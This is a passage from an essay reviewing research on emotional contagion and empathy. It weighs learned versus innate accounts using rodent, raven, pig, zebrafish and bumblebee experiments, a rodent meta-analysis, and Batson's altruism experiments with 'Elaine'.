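The theories differ more over contagion between species. Heyes explains contagion between dogs and people by their shared history, in which the same loud noises startle both and the same visitors please both. A dog that had never lived with people should therefore catch little emotion from them, unless human signs of emotion happened to resemble dogs' own. The perception-action model doesn't require a shared history, although it too predicts weaker responses to less similar species. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which dogs' cortisol, a stress hormone, rose when human infants cried, and the dogs became both alert and submissive. To decide between the theories, we would need to know how dogs that have never met a baby react to one crying, and whether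 a baby's cry sounds to them like a puppy's.

Learned Matching also implies that cultures should differ in contagion itself, as well as in how people interpret or control it. Cultures with more mirroring and more shared emotion should have more contagion. Heyes cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 63 countries that found marked differences in empathic concern, with higher levels in collectivist cultures. But empathic concern is a form of sympathy, and the questionnaire's separate scale for personal distress is arguably closer to contagion.

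Vreden and colleagues found that Ugandan and British infants respond similarly to crying. This is consistent with Heyes's Learned Matching hypothesis, which predicts that responses to crying should vary little across cultures because babies everywhere hear themselves cry. The hypothesis predicts larger differences in responses to faces, because babies depend on other people to learn those.

### Rodents with and without earlier shocks

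Experimenters can control a rat's experience far better than a baby's. If contagion depends on earlier experience of fear or pain together with its signs, animals without that experience should be unaffected by another animal's fear.

This research began with *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (Church, 1959), which measured how much rats slowed their bar pressing while another rat was in pain. At first, any slowing soon wore off. Church then gave some rats six one-second shocks, each after another rat had been shocked for 30 seconds. Afterwards, these rats pressed much less when another rat showed pain. The effect gradually faded but was still present ten days later. It was weaker in rats whose shocks had been unconnected with another's pain and absent in rats that had received no shocks.

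Heyes cites Church in support of the claim that rodents catch fear "only" if they have had shocks themselves. Preston and de Waal cite the same experiment to argue that conditioning can't be the whole explanation, because even the rats that hadn't been shocked reacted at first, though they soon got used to it. Findings in pigeons support their view. Watanabe and Ono (1986) found that, before any conditioning, every pigeon they tested responded less on its task when a neighbouring bird reacted to shocks. This reaction also weakened with repetition. It may have been contagion, or the pigeons may have been distracted by a bird flapping next door.

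The strong effect in Church's main group isn't clear evidence of contagion either. Those rats had learned that another rat's pain meant a shock for them within half a minute, and a flashing light could have given the same warning. The rats whose own shocks were unconnected to another rat's are more relevant to Heyes's hypothesis, because nothing had taught them that another's pain predicted their own. They could have linked their own squeaks and smells with pain, and then reacted to similar ones from another rat. But the shocks might simply have made them jumpier.

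Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, made a similar comparison without making one rat's pain a warning of the other's. They gave some female rats four brief shocks, and one more the next day as a reminder. A day later, they put each rat in a different chamber with a cage-mate behind a perforated screen, and gave the cage-mate five shocks. Rats that had been shocked earlier froze while the cage-mate was shocked. The other rats froze slightly more than they had before the cage-mate's shocks began, but the increase was not significant.

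To rule out simpler causes, the researchers tested the rats in a chamber that looked and smelled different from the one where they had been shocked, so the rats weren't just remembering where they had been hurt. In a control condition, the shock device ran as usual but a plastic floor protected the cage-mate, and the experienced rats did not freeze as they did when the cage-mate was in pain. Atsak and colleagues explain their results by Hebbian learning, in which brain cells that are active together become more strongly connected. On this account, a rat being shocked feels pain while hearing and smelling its own reactions, and similar signals from a cage-mate later revive part of the experience. But they acknowledge that the earlier shocks may have left the rats more anxious and so more sensitive to any sign of distress.

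A later experiment with freezing rats addressed this alternative. When a rat freezes, the rustle of its movements stops, and another rat that has had shocks will freeze when it hears the silence. According to *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* (2023), rats that had been able to freeze during their own shocks later showed fear at the silence, but rats that experimenters had kept from freezing did not. Both groups had received shocks, so greater anxiety afterward can't explain the difference. The rats apparently had to experience fear together with their own stillness, which is very close to the process Heyes proposes for babies and their cries.

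The evidence is mixed on whether rats learn to respond to ultrasonic calls by hearing their own. In one experiment, rats later responded less to such calls if researchers had switched off part of the brain's hearing pathway while the rats were being shocked, which is consistent with this kind of learning. In another, rats that surgery had left unable to call during their shocks still responded to calls later.

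The main evidence that fear contagion doesn't require earlier shocks comes from Jeon and colleagues. They gave a mouse repeated shocks while a male mouse that had never been shocked observed from behind a transparent partition. The observer froze, and it froze again when it returned to the same chamber the next day, but not in a new chamber, so it had learned to fear the place without being hurt there. An opaque partition reduced the freezing but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that sound and smell contributed as well as sight.

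The strength of the shocks may explain why these mice reacted when other untrained animals didn't. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice* (2013), observers froze only if they had received a similar shock the day before. The researchers note that they gave the mice being observed just six shocks, which were shorter, weaker and further apart than those Jeon and colleagues used. They conclude that severe distress can affect an untrained mouse, while milder distress affects only a mouse that has been through something similar.

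Heyes's "only" is therefore too strong. Learned Matching could still be right, because a mouse that has never been shocked has still been frightened many times. Atsak and colleagues make a similar point about their untrained rats, which had been flown from the United States and handled by strangers. A mouse can link its own squeaks with such frights, and it may have learned what a frightened mouse looks like from times when something startled the whole cage. But this defence makes the hypothesis harder to test, since no normally reared animal then counts as untrained.

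The observing mice may also not have caught the other mouse's fear, since, as Jeon and colleagues point out, they might find a mouse reacting violently to shocks threatening in itself. Jeon and colleagues also found that numbing the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in the unpleasantness of pain, impaired learning from another mouse's shocks but not from the observer's own. This shows that the brain handles the two kinds of learning differently, but not whether the region's response to others is innate or learned, since either kind of link could depend on it.

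Judging by the animal experiments, animals probably respond somewhat to another's strong distress before they have had the same experience, and similar experience makes the response much stronger. The freezing experiment is good evidence that rats learn part of this response in the way Heyes describes. Atsak and colleagues suggest that a few signs of distress may be inborn triggers, and that animals learn to respond to other signs.

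### Reversing the response in adults

Heyes's human evidence includes a 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues. Adults watched another person's emotional reactions while having experiences of their own. In congruent training, for example, they felt distress when the other person did, while in incongruent training they felt pleasure instead. The researchers measured bodily arousal and facial expressions and asked people what they felt. Empathic responses increased after congruent training and decreased after incongruent training. After only 16 incongruent trials, people's faces and bodies showed either indifference to the other person or reactions that the researchers called "envious" and "sadistic".

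Conditioning can change an adult's matching responses, but this doesn't show that conditioning created them, because training can also alter innate responses. A dog that naturally flinches from a loud noise may come to welcome it if food always follows. When adults learned to respond with pleasure to another person's distress because it had become a sign of something pleasant, their original discomfort may have remained, masked by the new pleasure.

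More recent work suggests that such training also affects how people treat each other. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, in which another person's mental states predicted participants' own financial outcomes. For some participants, the other person's happiness went with their own gains, and for others the pairing was reversed. Those in the first group reported more empathic feelings towards the person in new situations, and the values they had learned influenced their later choices to help. But participants learned about a person's mental states in general rather than a particular cry or expression, so the results are better evidence that people can learn to care about somebody than that babies learn to catch distress.

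### Twins, and learning with a bias

Twin studies may seem a more direct way to find out whether contagion is innate. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes probably contribute to differences in it. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences that is due to genetic differences, is twice the gap between the two correlations:

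h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If empathy scores correlated at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.4.

Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy but denies that this shows an inherited matching mechanism. The measures in twin studies mix contagion with understanding others' emotions and with more deliberate forms of empathy. Scores would also be heritable if genes instead affected how interested people are in others, how well they recognise emotions or how well they regulate their own. Evidence about genes related to the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it can't decide between them.

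Better measures would solve only part of the problem, since heritability describes how much genes contribute to differences between people, not whether a trait is innate. Differences in reading ability are heritable, yet everyone who reads had to learn. Genes give nearly everyone two eyes, but the number of eyes has very little heritability because it hardly varies. Even a twin study that measured contagion perfectly could therefore find high heritability for a learned response or low heritability for an innate one. Researchers would learn more from finding that genes affect how well people match emotions but not how quickly they learn other associations.

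On an intermediate view, people learn to match others' emotions but inherit a bias that makes matching associations easier to learn than mismatching ones. Rats have a similar kind of bias, as they readily learn to avoid a taste that came before nausea, but not a light that did. Heyes reports finding no evidence of such a bias in contagion, and argues that the adults studied by Englis and colleagues would not have learned mismatched responses so quickly if there were one.

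That is a reasonable argument against a strong bias in adults. But a fair test would compare how fast people learn matching and mismatched responses to an unfamiliar sign of emotion. The bias might also operate mainly in infancy, when the associations first form. On the other hand, matching could become common without a bias, because babies rarely cry when they are happy.

### How easily contagion could be unlearned

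If Learned Matching is right, contagion should fade unless the crying a child hears keeps coinciding with her own distress. Suppose a child at nursery hears crying twenty times in a week. Twice the crying is her own, and the other eighteen times she is content until it starts. Crying now coincides with her own distress only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the newborn. If she is upset in 5 per cent of quiet moments, ΔP has dropped from 0.8 to 0.05. The association should weaken, unless she learns to tell her own crying from other children's. In that case, she should stop responding to theirs but keep responding to her own.

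This assumes that the distress she catches doesn't count as a new pairing of crying with distress. On the simplest Hebbian account it would, and contagion would keep itself going, because each cry would produce the feeling that strengthens the link. On theories in which animals learn from prediction errors, the link weakens when the expected trouble doesn't arrive. Church's results favour these theories, since the rats' learned response gradually faded.

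Heyes warns that exposure to callous behaviour could undermine contagion. She takes physicians' weaker brain responses to others' pain as a sign that ordinary experience can have such effects. But her hypothesis implies that each generation should acquire contagious crying as long as babies hear themselves cry, however callous the adults around them are. Contagion from faces would be more vulnerable, because it depends on people who mirror babies and share their emotions.

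An innate link would need no such training, and nativists usually expect evolution to have kept common experiences, such as seeing others in pain, from weakening it. An innate response may still fade with repetition. Rats and pigeons with no relevant training quickly got used to their neighbours' distress, while Church's trained rats still reacted after ten days. But if the link is innate, the faded response should recover, as such responses usually do after a rest or when the signal changes. Learned responses can also return, so a brief recovery wouldn't prove that contagion was innate. A full recovery in someone who had gone years without any matching experience would be much harder for Heyes to explain.

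If people inherit a bias towards matching others' emotions, they could still become indifferent to others' distress, but a few shared misfortunes should be enough to restore the response. Learning to enjoy others' distress would be harder and require continued training to maintain. To test this view, it matters more how long the "sadistic" responses lasted in the adults Englis and colleagues studied than how quickly they appeared.

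## Emotional contagion in other animals

Heyes and the nativists disagree about how a rat comes to freeze at another rat's pain, but both infer from the freezing that it has caught the other rat's fear. Rats also keep still to listen, however, and a rat may have learned that squeaks come before shocks. Researchers who want to use animals to trace the origins of human concern must first show that a feeling passed from one animal to another, not just a movement or a warning.

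### How researchers infer a mood

In *Social information about others' affective states in a human‐altered world*, Hahn, McDowall and colleagues (2026) treat an emotion as a conscious feeling together with changes in behaviour, the body, the brain and decision-making. Researchers can measure these changes in an animal, but they cannot measure the feeling or be certain that the animal has one.

In animals, as in babies, matching behaviour may be only mimicry, and a racing heart shows only arousal. Brain recordings can show that the same cells respond to an animal's own pain and to another's, but cells that react to any alarming event would also respond to both. None of these measures reliably shows whether the animal feels good or bad, so researchers have turned to judgement-bias tests.

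In a judgement-bias test, an animal first learns that one cue means food and another means no food, or something unpleasant such as a loud noise. The researcher then presents a cue halfway between the two. An animal that responds as if food were coming counts as optimistic, and one that responds as if it weren't counts as pessimistic. Suppose the animal expects a reward worth G with probability p, and approaching for nothing costs it L. Approaching is then worthwhile if

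pG > (1 − p)L

If G and L are equal, the animal should approach whenever p is above 0.5. A bad mood might lower p from 0.98 to 0.93 for the food cue, and the animal would still approach. For the halfway cue, a drop from 0.52 to 0.47 would be enough to keep it away. Researchers often time the approach. An animal that is merely tired or full should be slow to approach the food cue as well as the halfway cue, so researchers can use the trained cues to check for this.

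Hahn and colleagues explain why mood might affect p. Dangerous surroundings tend to put animals in a bad state, so a bad state is some evidence that more trouble is coming. Studies generally find that animals in better states judge ambiguous cues more optimistically, although researchers have to assume which animals are in the better state.

Researchers can test for contagion by letting one animal watch another and then giving the observer a judgement-bias test. The test requires an action that the observer didn't see the other animal perform, so simple copying can't explain the result.

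### Ravens that watched a disappointed partner

Adriaense, Bugnyar and colleagues tested eight ravens in pairs for emotional contagion in 2019. Science News' *Bad moods could be contagious among ravens* describes the procedure. Each bird learned that a box in one place held cheese and a box in another was empty. The researchers then put a box in a new place and timed how long the bird took to approach it.

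Next, the researchers showed one raven dog food and raw carrots, which ravens find unappealing and like less than dog food, and then took one of the two away. Birds left with the dog food moved their heads and bodies as they studied it. Birds left with the carrots paid them less attention and sometimes kicked or scratched elsewhere. The partner watched from a separate compartment where it couldn't see the food or the experimenter, so it could react only to the other bird's behaviour. The partner then took the judgement-bias test again. Each bird went through this four times, twice with each food.

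Observers that had seen a partner left with carrots typically took more than twice as long to approach the ambiguous box as they had before, while those that had seen a partner with dog food took about as long as before.

Mimicry is an unlikely explanation, because the observers in this experiment hardly showed any of the behaviour they had watched, according to *Testing the contagious nature of allopreening*, a later study of ravens. Arousal doesn't explain the result well either, since the birds with dog food were livelier, and watching them made no difference.

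The observers may simply have learned something about the food, and this is harder to rule out. A raven that sees its partner turn away from an unseen meal might expect less from the next box without feeling any worse. Hahn and colleagues describe great tits that watched another bird drop seeds and wipe its beak, and afterwards avoided that food. The ravens' caution was less specific, because it extended to a box that their partner had never touched, in a new place. But both the meal and the box involved food from the same researchers. A better test would use an ambiguous cue unrelated to food, such as a passage that might lead to a companion or to a dead end.

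The researchers also didn't test the mood of the birds that got the carrots. This makes it hard to confirm that the observers picked up a feeling rather than a set of behaviours, as PBS's *Seeing friends disappointed bums us out* points out. Preston, who developed the perception-action model with de Waal, replies in the same article that emotions usually come with reliable behaviour and researchers have to start somewhere. That is fair, but contagion requires two similar states, and there is good evidence only for the observers' state.

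The researchers suggest that good moods didn't spread because negative reactions are easier to provoke or notice, or because animals pay more attention to negative events. They tested only eight birds, so they could also have missed a modest effect. Similarly, *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* found no such bias in marmosets (small monkeys) that watched others. The observers instead behaved in ways that suggested competition, perhaps because watching another animal get a treat isn't pleasant.

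### Play in young ravens

Play may be a better way to study good moods. Osvath and Sima (2014), in *Sub-adult Ravens Synchronize their Play*, proposed a way to tell a playful mood from mimicry. If one raven plays with an object and another responds with a different kind of play, such as aerobatics, the second raven can't be copying the first one's movements.

Wenig, Boucherie and Bugnyar (2021), in *Early evidence for emotional play contagion in juvenile ravens*, applied this idea to ten hand-raised ravens, first at three months old and again at six. They separated one bird from the other nine with wire mesh and filmed them all for ten minutes. They then gave either the single bird or the group a board with tubes and colourful loose objects, and filmed for another twenty minutes. The observers, the birds without the board, had sticks and old toys, so they could have copied the object play.

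| Observers' play, seconds per minute | Before the board arrived | While others had the board |
|---|---|---|
| With objects | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Locomotion (play jumps, play flights, hanging) | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Social | 0.008 | 0.125 |

Locomotion play (*p* < 0.001) and social play (*p* = 0.023) became more likely while others had the board, but object play did not (*p* = 0.77). The ravens' age made no significant difference. Wenig and colleagues conclude that the observers caught a playful mood without copying anyone, and that emotional contagion therefore doesn't depend on mimicry.

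The effect is smaller than it looks from the raw counts. Observers showed locomotion play 36 times before the board arrived and 83 times afterwards, but the second period was twice as long, so an unchanged rate would have produced about 72. Most of the difference was in how long they played. Social play rose more steeply, but only from 5 instances to 20.

Object play didn't increase, which is good evidence against mimicry, but arousal could explain the results about as well as a playful mood. Nine young ravens that can see new toys but can't reach them might well hop about and fly back and forth out of excitement or frustration. The researchers ran ten control trials in which the board lay in the separate compartment with no bird beside it, and the ravens played little. This suggests that seeing the board wasn't enough to make them play, but it doesn't show whether the others felt playful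 or left out when a companion had it.

Adriaense and colleagues also doubt that play always signals a good mood, because adult male chimpanzees use it to reduce social tension. They criticised Osvath and Sima for reporting no other signs of positive emotion, and the same objection applies to the later experiment. A judgement-bias test straight after the play session would help to answer this objection.

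The study of preening has a similar problem. Ravens that had watched others preen each other were more likely to do so themselves, were friendlier in other ways and spent more time near a companion. A good mood may have spread between the birds, but the researchers acknowledge that the other friendly behaviour may have been unfinished attempts at preening.

### Pain and fear in mice and rats

In the best-known experiment on pain contagion, Langford and colleagues (2006) injected mice with dilute acetic acid, which causes stomach pain and makes them writhe. Mice writhed more beside a cage-mate that was also in pain, but not beside a stranger in pain. Seeing a cage-mate in pain also made them more sensitive to heat. Mimicry can't explain this, because pulling a paw away from heat is a different movement from writhing.

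When researchers gave two cage-mates different amounts of pain, each mouse's behaviour shifted towards the other's. A mouse in severe pain showed less of it beside a cage-mate in milder pain. Stress at seeing another mouse suffer should not have had this calming effect, although a relatively calm companion might soothe a mouse in some other way. The observers also seem to have caught something close to pain itself, because they became more sensitive to pain and not just more alert.

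Researchers are less sure how mice detect each other's state. Nakamura, Nomoto and colleagues (2024), in *Visual and olfactory signals of conspecifics induce emotional contagion in mice*, point out that the pain effect persisted after experimenters damaged the lining of the nose, but that a separate organ for sensing pheromones was left intact. In their own experiment on fear, they played each mouse a video of an unfamiliar mouse receiving shocks, while a tube delivered urine from a shocked mouse, urine from an unshocked mouse, or water. The observers came from a strain descended from wild Japanese mice. Mice of this strain had frozen far more than standard laboratory mice when they watched a live mouse receive shocks.

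Observers froze much more with the shocked mouse's urine than with water or ordinary urine. With those two liquids, the video did not significantly increase freezing. The shocked mouse's urine had much less effect when the researchers pixelated the video, but turning off the sound made no difference. So the mice needed both the smell and a clear picture to respond strongly.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that shocked mice release an alarm pheromone in their urine. This is compatible with emotional contagion, because a chemical that one frightened mouse releases and that frightens another is a sign of emotion, much like a cry. Even an inborn response to it would be contagion, provided that the observer becomes afraid, which freezing alone doesn't establish. The researchers also note that the shocked mice were in pain as well as afraid, so the experiment can't show which state spread.

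Carrillo and colleagues (2019) looked for a shared state in the brain by recording single cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats, the region that Jeon and colleagues had numbed in mice. Some cells responded both when a laser caused the rat pain and when the rat saw another receive shocks. Most of these cells did not respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear. The researchers could also use the cells' activity while a rat watched another in pain to work out how intense the rat's own pain from the laser was, which suggests that the cells represent the rat's own pain and the other's in a similar way.

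This is the most informative of the rodent experiments because the researchers also played a frightening tone. If the cells signalled arousal or danger in general, they should have responded to the tone, but they didn't. When the researchers silenced the region containing these cells, rats froze less when another rat was shocked but as much as before at the tone, so the region isn't needed for freezing itself. Mimicry explains little here, because the cells also responded when a laser hurt the rat itself and there was no behavior to copy. The experiment doesn't show what the observing rat felt, but it is hard to see what further evidence of a shared state an animal that can't talk could provide.

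### Opposite responses to pain and fear

If caught feelings lead to concern, animals that catch another's distress should approach it. Du, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors*, combined 30 studies of rats and mice to find out whether they do. In many of these studies, the observer could choose between two side chambers, for example one with a distressed animal and one with a calm animal. The researchers converted each result into a correlation *r* and then into a scale suitable for averaging:

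Zr = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Positive values mean that observers approached the distressed animal, and negative values mean that they avoided it. For small effects, Zr is almost the same as *r*.

| | Average Zr | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, other in pain | 0.178 | 0.068 to 0.288 | 16 |
| Approach, other afraid | −0.067 | −0.125 to −0.010 | 52 |
| – observer saw the shocks | −0.253 | −0.339 to −0.168 | 22 |
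| – observer did not see them | 0.081 | 0.004 to 0.157 | 30 |
| – mice | −0.364 | −0.497 to −0.232 | 11 |
| – rats | 0.000 | −0.063 to 0.063 | 41 |
| – males | −0.131 | −0.195 to −0.066 | 42 |
| – females | 0.154 | 0.032 to 0.276 | 10 |

On average, rodents approach an animal in pain and avoid a frightened one. In Du and colleagues' own figures, however, rats showed no avoidance and females approached, which contradicts their claim that the avoidance is common to both species and both sexes. The overall average shows slight avoidance because a few mouse results show strong avoidance.

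The difference in helping was much larger. Observers licked and groomed animals in pain far more than controls (Zr = 0.998, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.76), while the increase for frightened animals was small and not statistically significant (Zr = 0.110). Each average comes from only five studies, and fewer than half of the review's 30 studies reported that the people scoring behaviour didn't know which animals were which.

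The caught emotion may not cause the difference. Researchers usually induce pain with an injection, which leaves a sore spot to lick and poses no threat to other animals. They usually induce fear with electric shocks, which leave no wound, and an observer that sees the shocks may learn to treat the shocked animal as a sign of danger. That would explain why observers avoided frightened animals only if they had watched the shocks. Shocks also hurt, so the "fear" studies involve pain as well. To find out whether the emotion matters, researchers would have to measure it in the observers and check whether those that caught more pain gave more help.

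Du and colleagues also call approach a sign of positive "emotional valence", but this confuses what an animal does with how it feels. A mouse that catches another's pain presumably feels bad and approaches anyway. Why it approaches is a separate question, as it is with rats that free trapped companions. The figures do show that contagion can lead an animal to approach another in distress or to keep away, depending on the circumstances.

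### Pigs listening through a wall

Farm pigs live close together and can't escape one another, so contagion could matter a good deal for their welfare. Reimert, Bolhuis and colleagues (2014), in *Emotions on the loose*, studied 96 young female pigs in pens of six. Over about three weeks, two pigs from each pen learned that one piece of music, either Bach or a military march, was followed by four minutes in a large compartment with straw, peat and chocolate raisins. The other piece was followed by four minutes alone in a small, bare compartment, where someone might restrain them with a nose sling, pop a balloon or blow air at them from a noisy vacuum cleaner.

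The researchers then brought in two untrained pen-mates. All four pigs waited together while the music played. Afterward, the untrained pair stood in a neutral compartment, where they could hear and smell the trained pigs but not see them.

The first stage tested whether pigs catch anticipation from each other. It failed because even the trained pigs didn't consistently behave differently when waiting for something good than when waiting for something bad. The untrained pigs didn't seem affected by the trained ones either, and the researchers left these results out of their analysis.

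The untrained pigs showed some signs of contagion during the treatments themselves. They stood alert 10.7 per cent of the time while their pen-mates had the bad treatment, compared with 3.8 per cent during the good one and 4.6 per cent when the trained pigs weren't there. They also held their ears back for 7.2 per cent of the time during the bad treatment, compared with 4.5 per cent during the good one and 3.8 per cent when the trained pigs were absent, but the difference between the bad and good treatments was not quite significant. The trained pigs urinated, defecated and tried to escape more often during the bad treatment, but the untrained pigs did not.

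The pigs couldn't see each other, so they weren't copying posture. But any pig that hears screaming next door can be expected to stand alert. Reimert and colleagues reply that pigs know these squeals from their home pen, and that barks, which are also loud, didn't have the same effect. So loudness alone wasn't responsible, but pigs may become alert at squeals because squeals often mean trouble, without feeling any of the squealer's distress. On this evidence, attention explains the pigs' behaviour about as well as contagion does.

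The response to the good treatment spread even less. The trained pigs played in nearly every pen, but the untrained pigs never did, although some untrained pigs had played in an earlier study by the same group. The researchers think the untrained pigs disliked the test room from the start. They also gave untrained pigs a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, to see whether it would strengthen contagion. It had no clear effect on the pigs that received it. But the trained pigs defecated slightly less during the bad treatment if their pen-mates had received oxytocin, perhaps because the hormone changed the pen-mates' grunts or smell. The researchers compared so many behaviours that this difference may also have been due to chance.

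### Zebrafish and bumblebees

Oxytocin had a much clearer effect in zebrafish. When zebrafish detect a chemical from the injured skin of another fish, they dart about and then freeze, and fish that only see this react in much the same way. Akinrinade and colleagues (2023) found that zebrafish bred to lack oxytocin or its receptor didn't match the distress of the fish they watched. Giving oxytocin to the fish that couldn't make it restored the response. The pigs in the earlier experiment already had their own oxytocin and were given extra, so the two results don't conflict.

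Mimicry is more plausible in fish than in the other cases here. Fish in shoals copy each other's movements all the time, and a fish that darts when its neighbours dart may not be frightened. Oxytocin might also make fish pay attention to their companions without being involved in fear. Still, the brain areas involved correspond to areas active in rodents that catch fear from other rodents, which would be a coincidence if the fish were only copying the shoal's movements.

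In 2025, Romero-González and colleagues reported that bumblebees catch good moods from each other. The bees learned that one colour meant sugar and another didn't, and then saw colours in between. They were more willing to try these ambiguous colours after being with a companion that had just received unexpected sugar, and seeing the companion was enough to produce the effect. The design rules out mimicry, as the raven experiment does. But a successful forager is also a sign that food is available, and bees that evolved to use such signs might search more eagerly without being in any kind of mood. They might also just be more active, in which case they should visit the sugarless colour faster too. The result is more surprising because neither ravens nor marmosets became more optimistic in comparable tests.

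### Which species have the best evidence

Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, rate rodents, great apes, dogs and wolves, and the crow family on a range of abilities related to empathy. They give all four groups the top score for sensitivity to whether another's emotion is good or bad, which they assess mainly by contagion, and they count the evidence for all four as convincing. But each group gets the score of its highest-scoring species, and the ratings don't depend on which rival explanations researchers have excluded. For instance, Newen and colleagues count it as contagion that rats play more with a playful partner, although a playful partner also invites them to play more often.

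A ranking by how well the experiments exclude mimicry, alarm and arousal looks less even:

| Animal | State | Best evidence | Main remaining doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Pain | Same brain cells respond to own and other's pain, but mostly not to a feared tone | Whether the rat feels anything | Strong |
| Mouse | Pain | Pain in a cage-mate increases sensitivity to heat | A soothing or stressful effect of company | Strong |
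| Raven | Disappointment | Slower approach to an ambiguous box | Lower expectations about food | Moderate |
| Hen | Chicks' distress | Several bodily and behavioural changes together | Heightened attention | Moderate |
| Zebrafish | Fear | Response depends on oxytocin | Copying of movements | Moderate |
| Bumblebee | Good mood | Readier approach to ambiguous colours | News about food, or greater activity | Suggestive |
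| Raven | Playfulness | More play of a different kind | Excitement or frustration | Suggestive |
| Pig | Distress | More standing alert | Attention to squeals | Weak |

The table omits great apes, our closest relatives, because much of the research on them concerns yawning or copied facial expressions, which may not involve shared emotion. The evidence on dogs is mixed. Adriaense and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs matched their owners' distress without matching their movements, but evidence from dogs' yawning is contradictory. Moods might spread among juvenile ravens, but *No Evidence for Contagious Yawning in Juvenile Ravens (Corvus corax)* suggests that yawns don't.

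Nearly all the stronger evidence concerns pain, fear or disappointment. This is partly because of what researchers have chosen to study, since the rodent studies that Du and colleagues reviewed were all about pain and fear. It may also be because catching these emotions was more useful in evolution, as an animal risks far more by missing its neighbour's fright, which could get it killed, than by missing its neighbour's good mood.

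## Personal distress, sympathy and helping

If a rat does catch another rat's distress, it can relieve its own in more than one way. It can help the other rat, which removes the cause, or it can just avoid the signs of the other's distress by moving away or turning its back. People have the same options. What an individual does after catching distress depends on what it wants and what else it could do.

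Helping alone therefore can't separate sympathy from a wish for relief. Daniel Batson's solution was to make leaving easy and see who still helped.

### Trading places with Elaine

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) classify motives by their ultimate goal. The visitor who rocks the baby to get some quiet has an egoistic motive, because calming the baby is only a means to that goal. A motive is altruistic if its ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern, his term for sympathy, produces altruistic motives.

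Batson and colleagues published the best-known test in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched a videotape that she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a memory task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was played by an actress. After two of the ten planned trials, Elaine showed obvious discomfort and explained that she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence as a child. The experimenter then wondered aloud whether the participant might take her place.

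The researchers varied how easily participants could escape and how similar Elaine seemed to them, which gave four conditions. Half the participants had agreed to watch only the first two trials and could now leave. The others had to watch all ten unless they swapped places with her. Participants had also read a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her values and interests look either very similar to their own or very different. The researchers expected participants to feel more sympathy when she seemed similar.

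Similarity might affect more than sympathy, so a second experiment manipulated how participants understood their own feelings. All of them took a placebo. The experimenters told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they could attribute any tenderness towards Elaine to the pill and see their reaction to her as distress. They told others that it would make them uneasy, so these participants could attribute any distress to the pill and see their reaction to Elaine as concern.

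| Participants who offered to swap | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: Elaine dissimilar | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Experiment 1: Elaine similar | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Experiment 2: mainly distress | 4 of 12 (33%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Experiment 2: mainly concern | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

If people help only to end their own distress, an easy exit should reduce helping, because they can escape the distress by leaving and avoid the shocks. The exit shouldn't matter if they want Elaine to stop suffering, since she would still suffer after they left. The researchers needed to test both groups because, with only people who felt concern, a sceptic could have said that the exit wasn't really easy or that nobody noticed it. The distressed participants noticed the exit and most of them took it.

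The groups were so small that either drop in helpers, from seven to two (*p* = 0.08 on a two-sided exact test) or from nine to four (*p* = 0.10), could be due to chance. Pooled, the results are 16 helpers of 23 against 6 of 23, a difference much harder to attribute to chance (*p* < 0.01). Later experiments also support the finding. In-Mind's *Altruism* counts over half a dozen with the same logic, and reports that people low in empathic concern consistently helped less when escape was easy.

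### Sadness, guilt and oneness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that people who feel for a victim become sad, and that they help because helping reliably cheers them up. On this account, being able to leave easily wouldn't make them less likely to help, because leaving wouldn't relieve their sadness. In the team's experiments, participants who felt concern for the victim helped less if they had just received money or praise, or if they believed that a pill had temporarily stopped their mood from changing, so that helping couldn't improve it.

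In 1989, Batson and colleagues replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to watch a film that would lift their mood whether or not they helped. If people help to cheer themselves up, those expecting the film had less reason to help. Yet participants who felt strong concern helped about as much whether or not they expected it. Batson's side also suspected that the money and the pill had distracted people from the victim. A defender of the sadness explanation can answer that only an improvement in the victim's situation relieves this kind of sadness. But the defender then needs to explain why a cheerful film wouldn't relieve it too, and concern for the victim is the obvious candidate.

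A related worry is that people who physically leave will still remember the victim, so leaving is not an easy escape if they expect guilt or unpleasant thoughts afterwards. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those among them who felt concern still helped.

Cialdini and colleagues raised a second challenge in 1997. They proposed that the conditions that produce empathic concern also produce a sense of oneness, in which people see part of themselves in the other, so that helping the other is partly helping oneself. They asked participants to imagine a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and measured oneness partly by having them choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathic concern no longer predicted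 willingness to help.

Batson and colleagues responded the same year with experiments in which the person in need belonged either to the participants' own group or to another one. If people helped because they merged themselves with the other person, the link between concern and helping should have depended on group membership or on measured overlap, but the experiments found no such dependence. Cialdini's statistical result is also weaker evidence against the role of concern than it looks. The circles used to measure overlap, which overlap more for a sister than for a stranger, probably measure closeness, and people feel more concern for those they are close to. Controlling for closeness can therefore remove a real effect of concern.

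Taken literally, oneness would also predict the wrong behaviour. People who lose the self–other distinction should be prone to personal distress, and in the Elaine experiments the distressed participants were the ones who left. I think Batson has the stronger argument in both exchanges, although neither reply rules out every self-interested motive.

### How much arousal is too much

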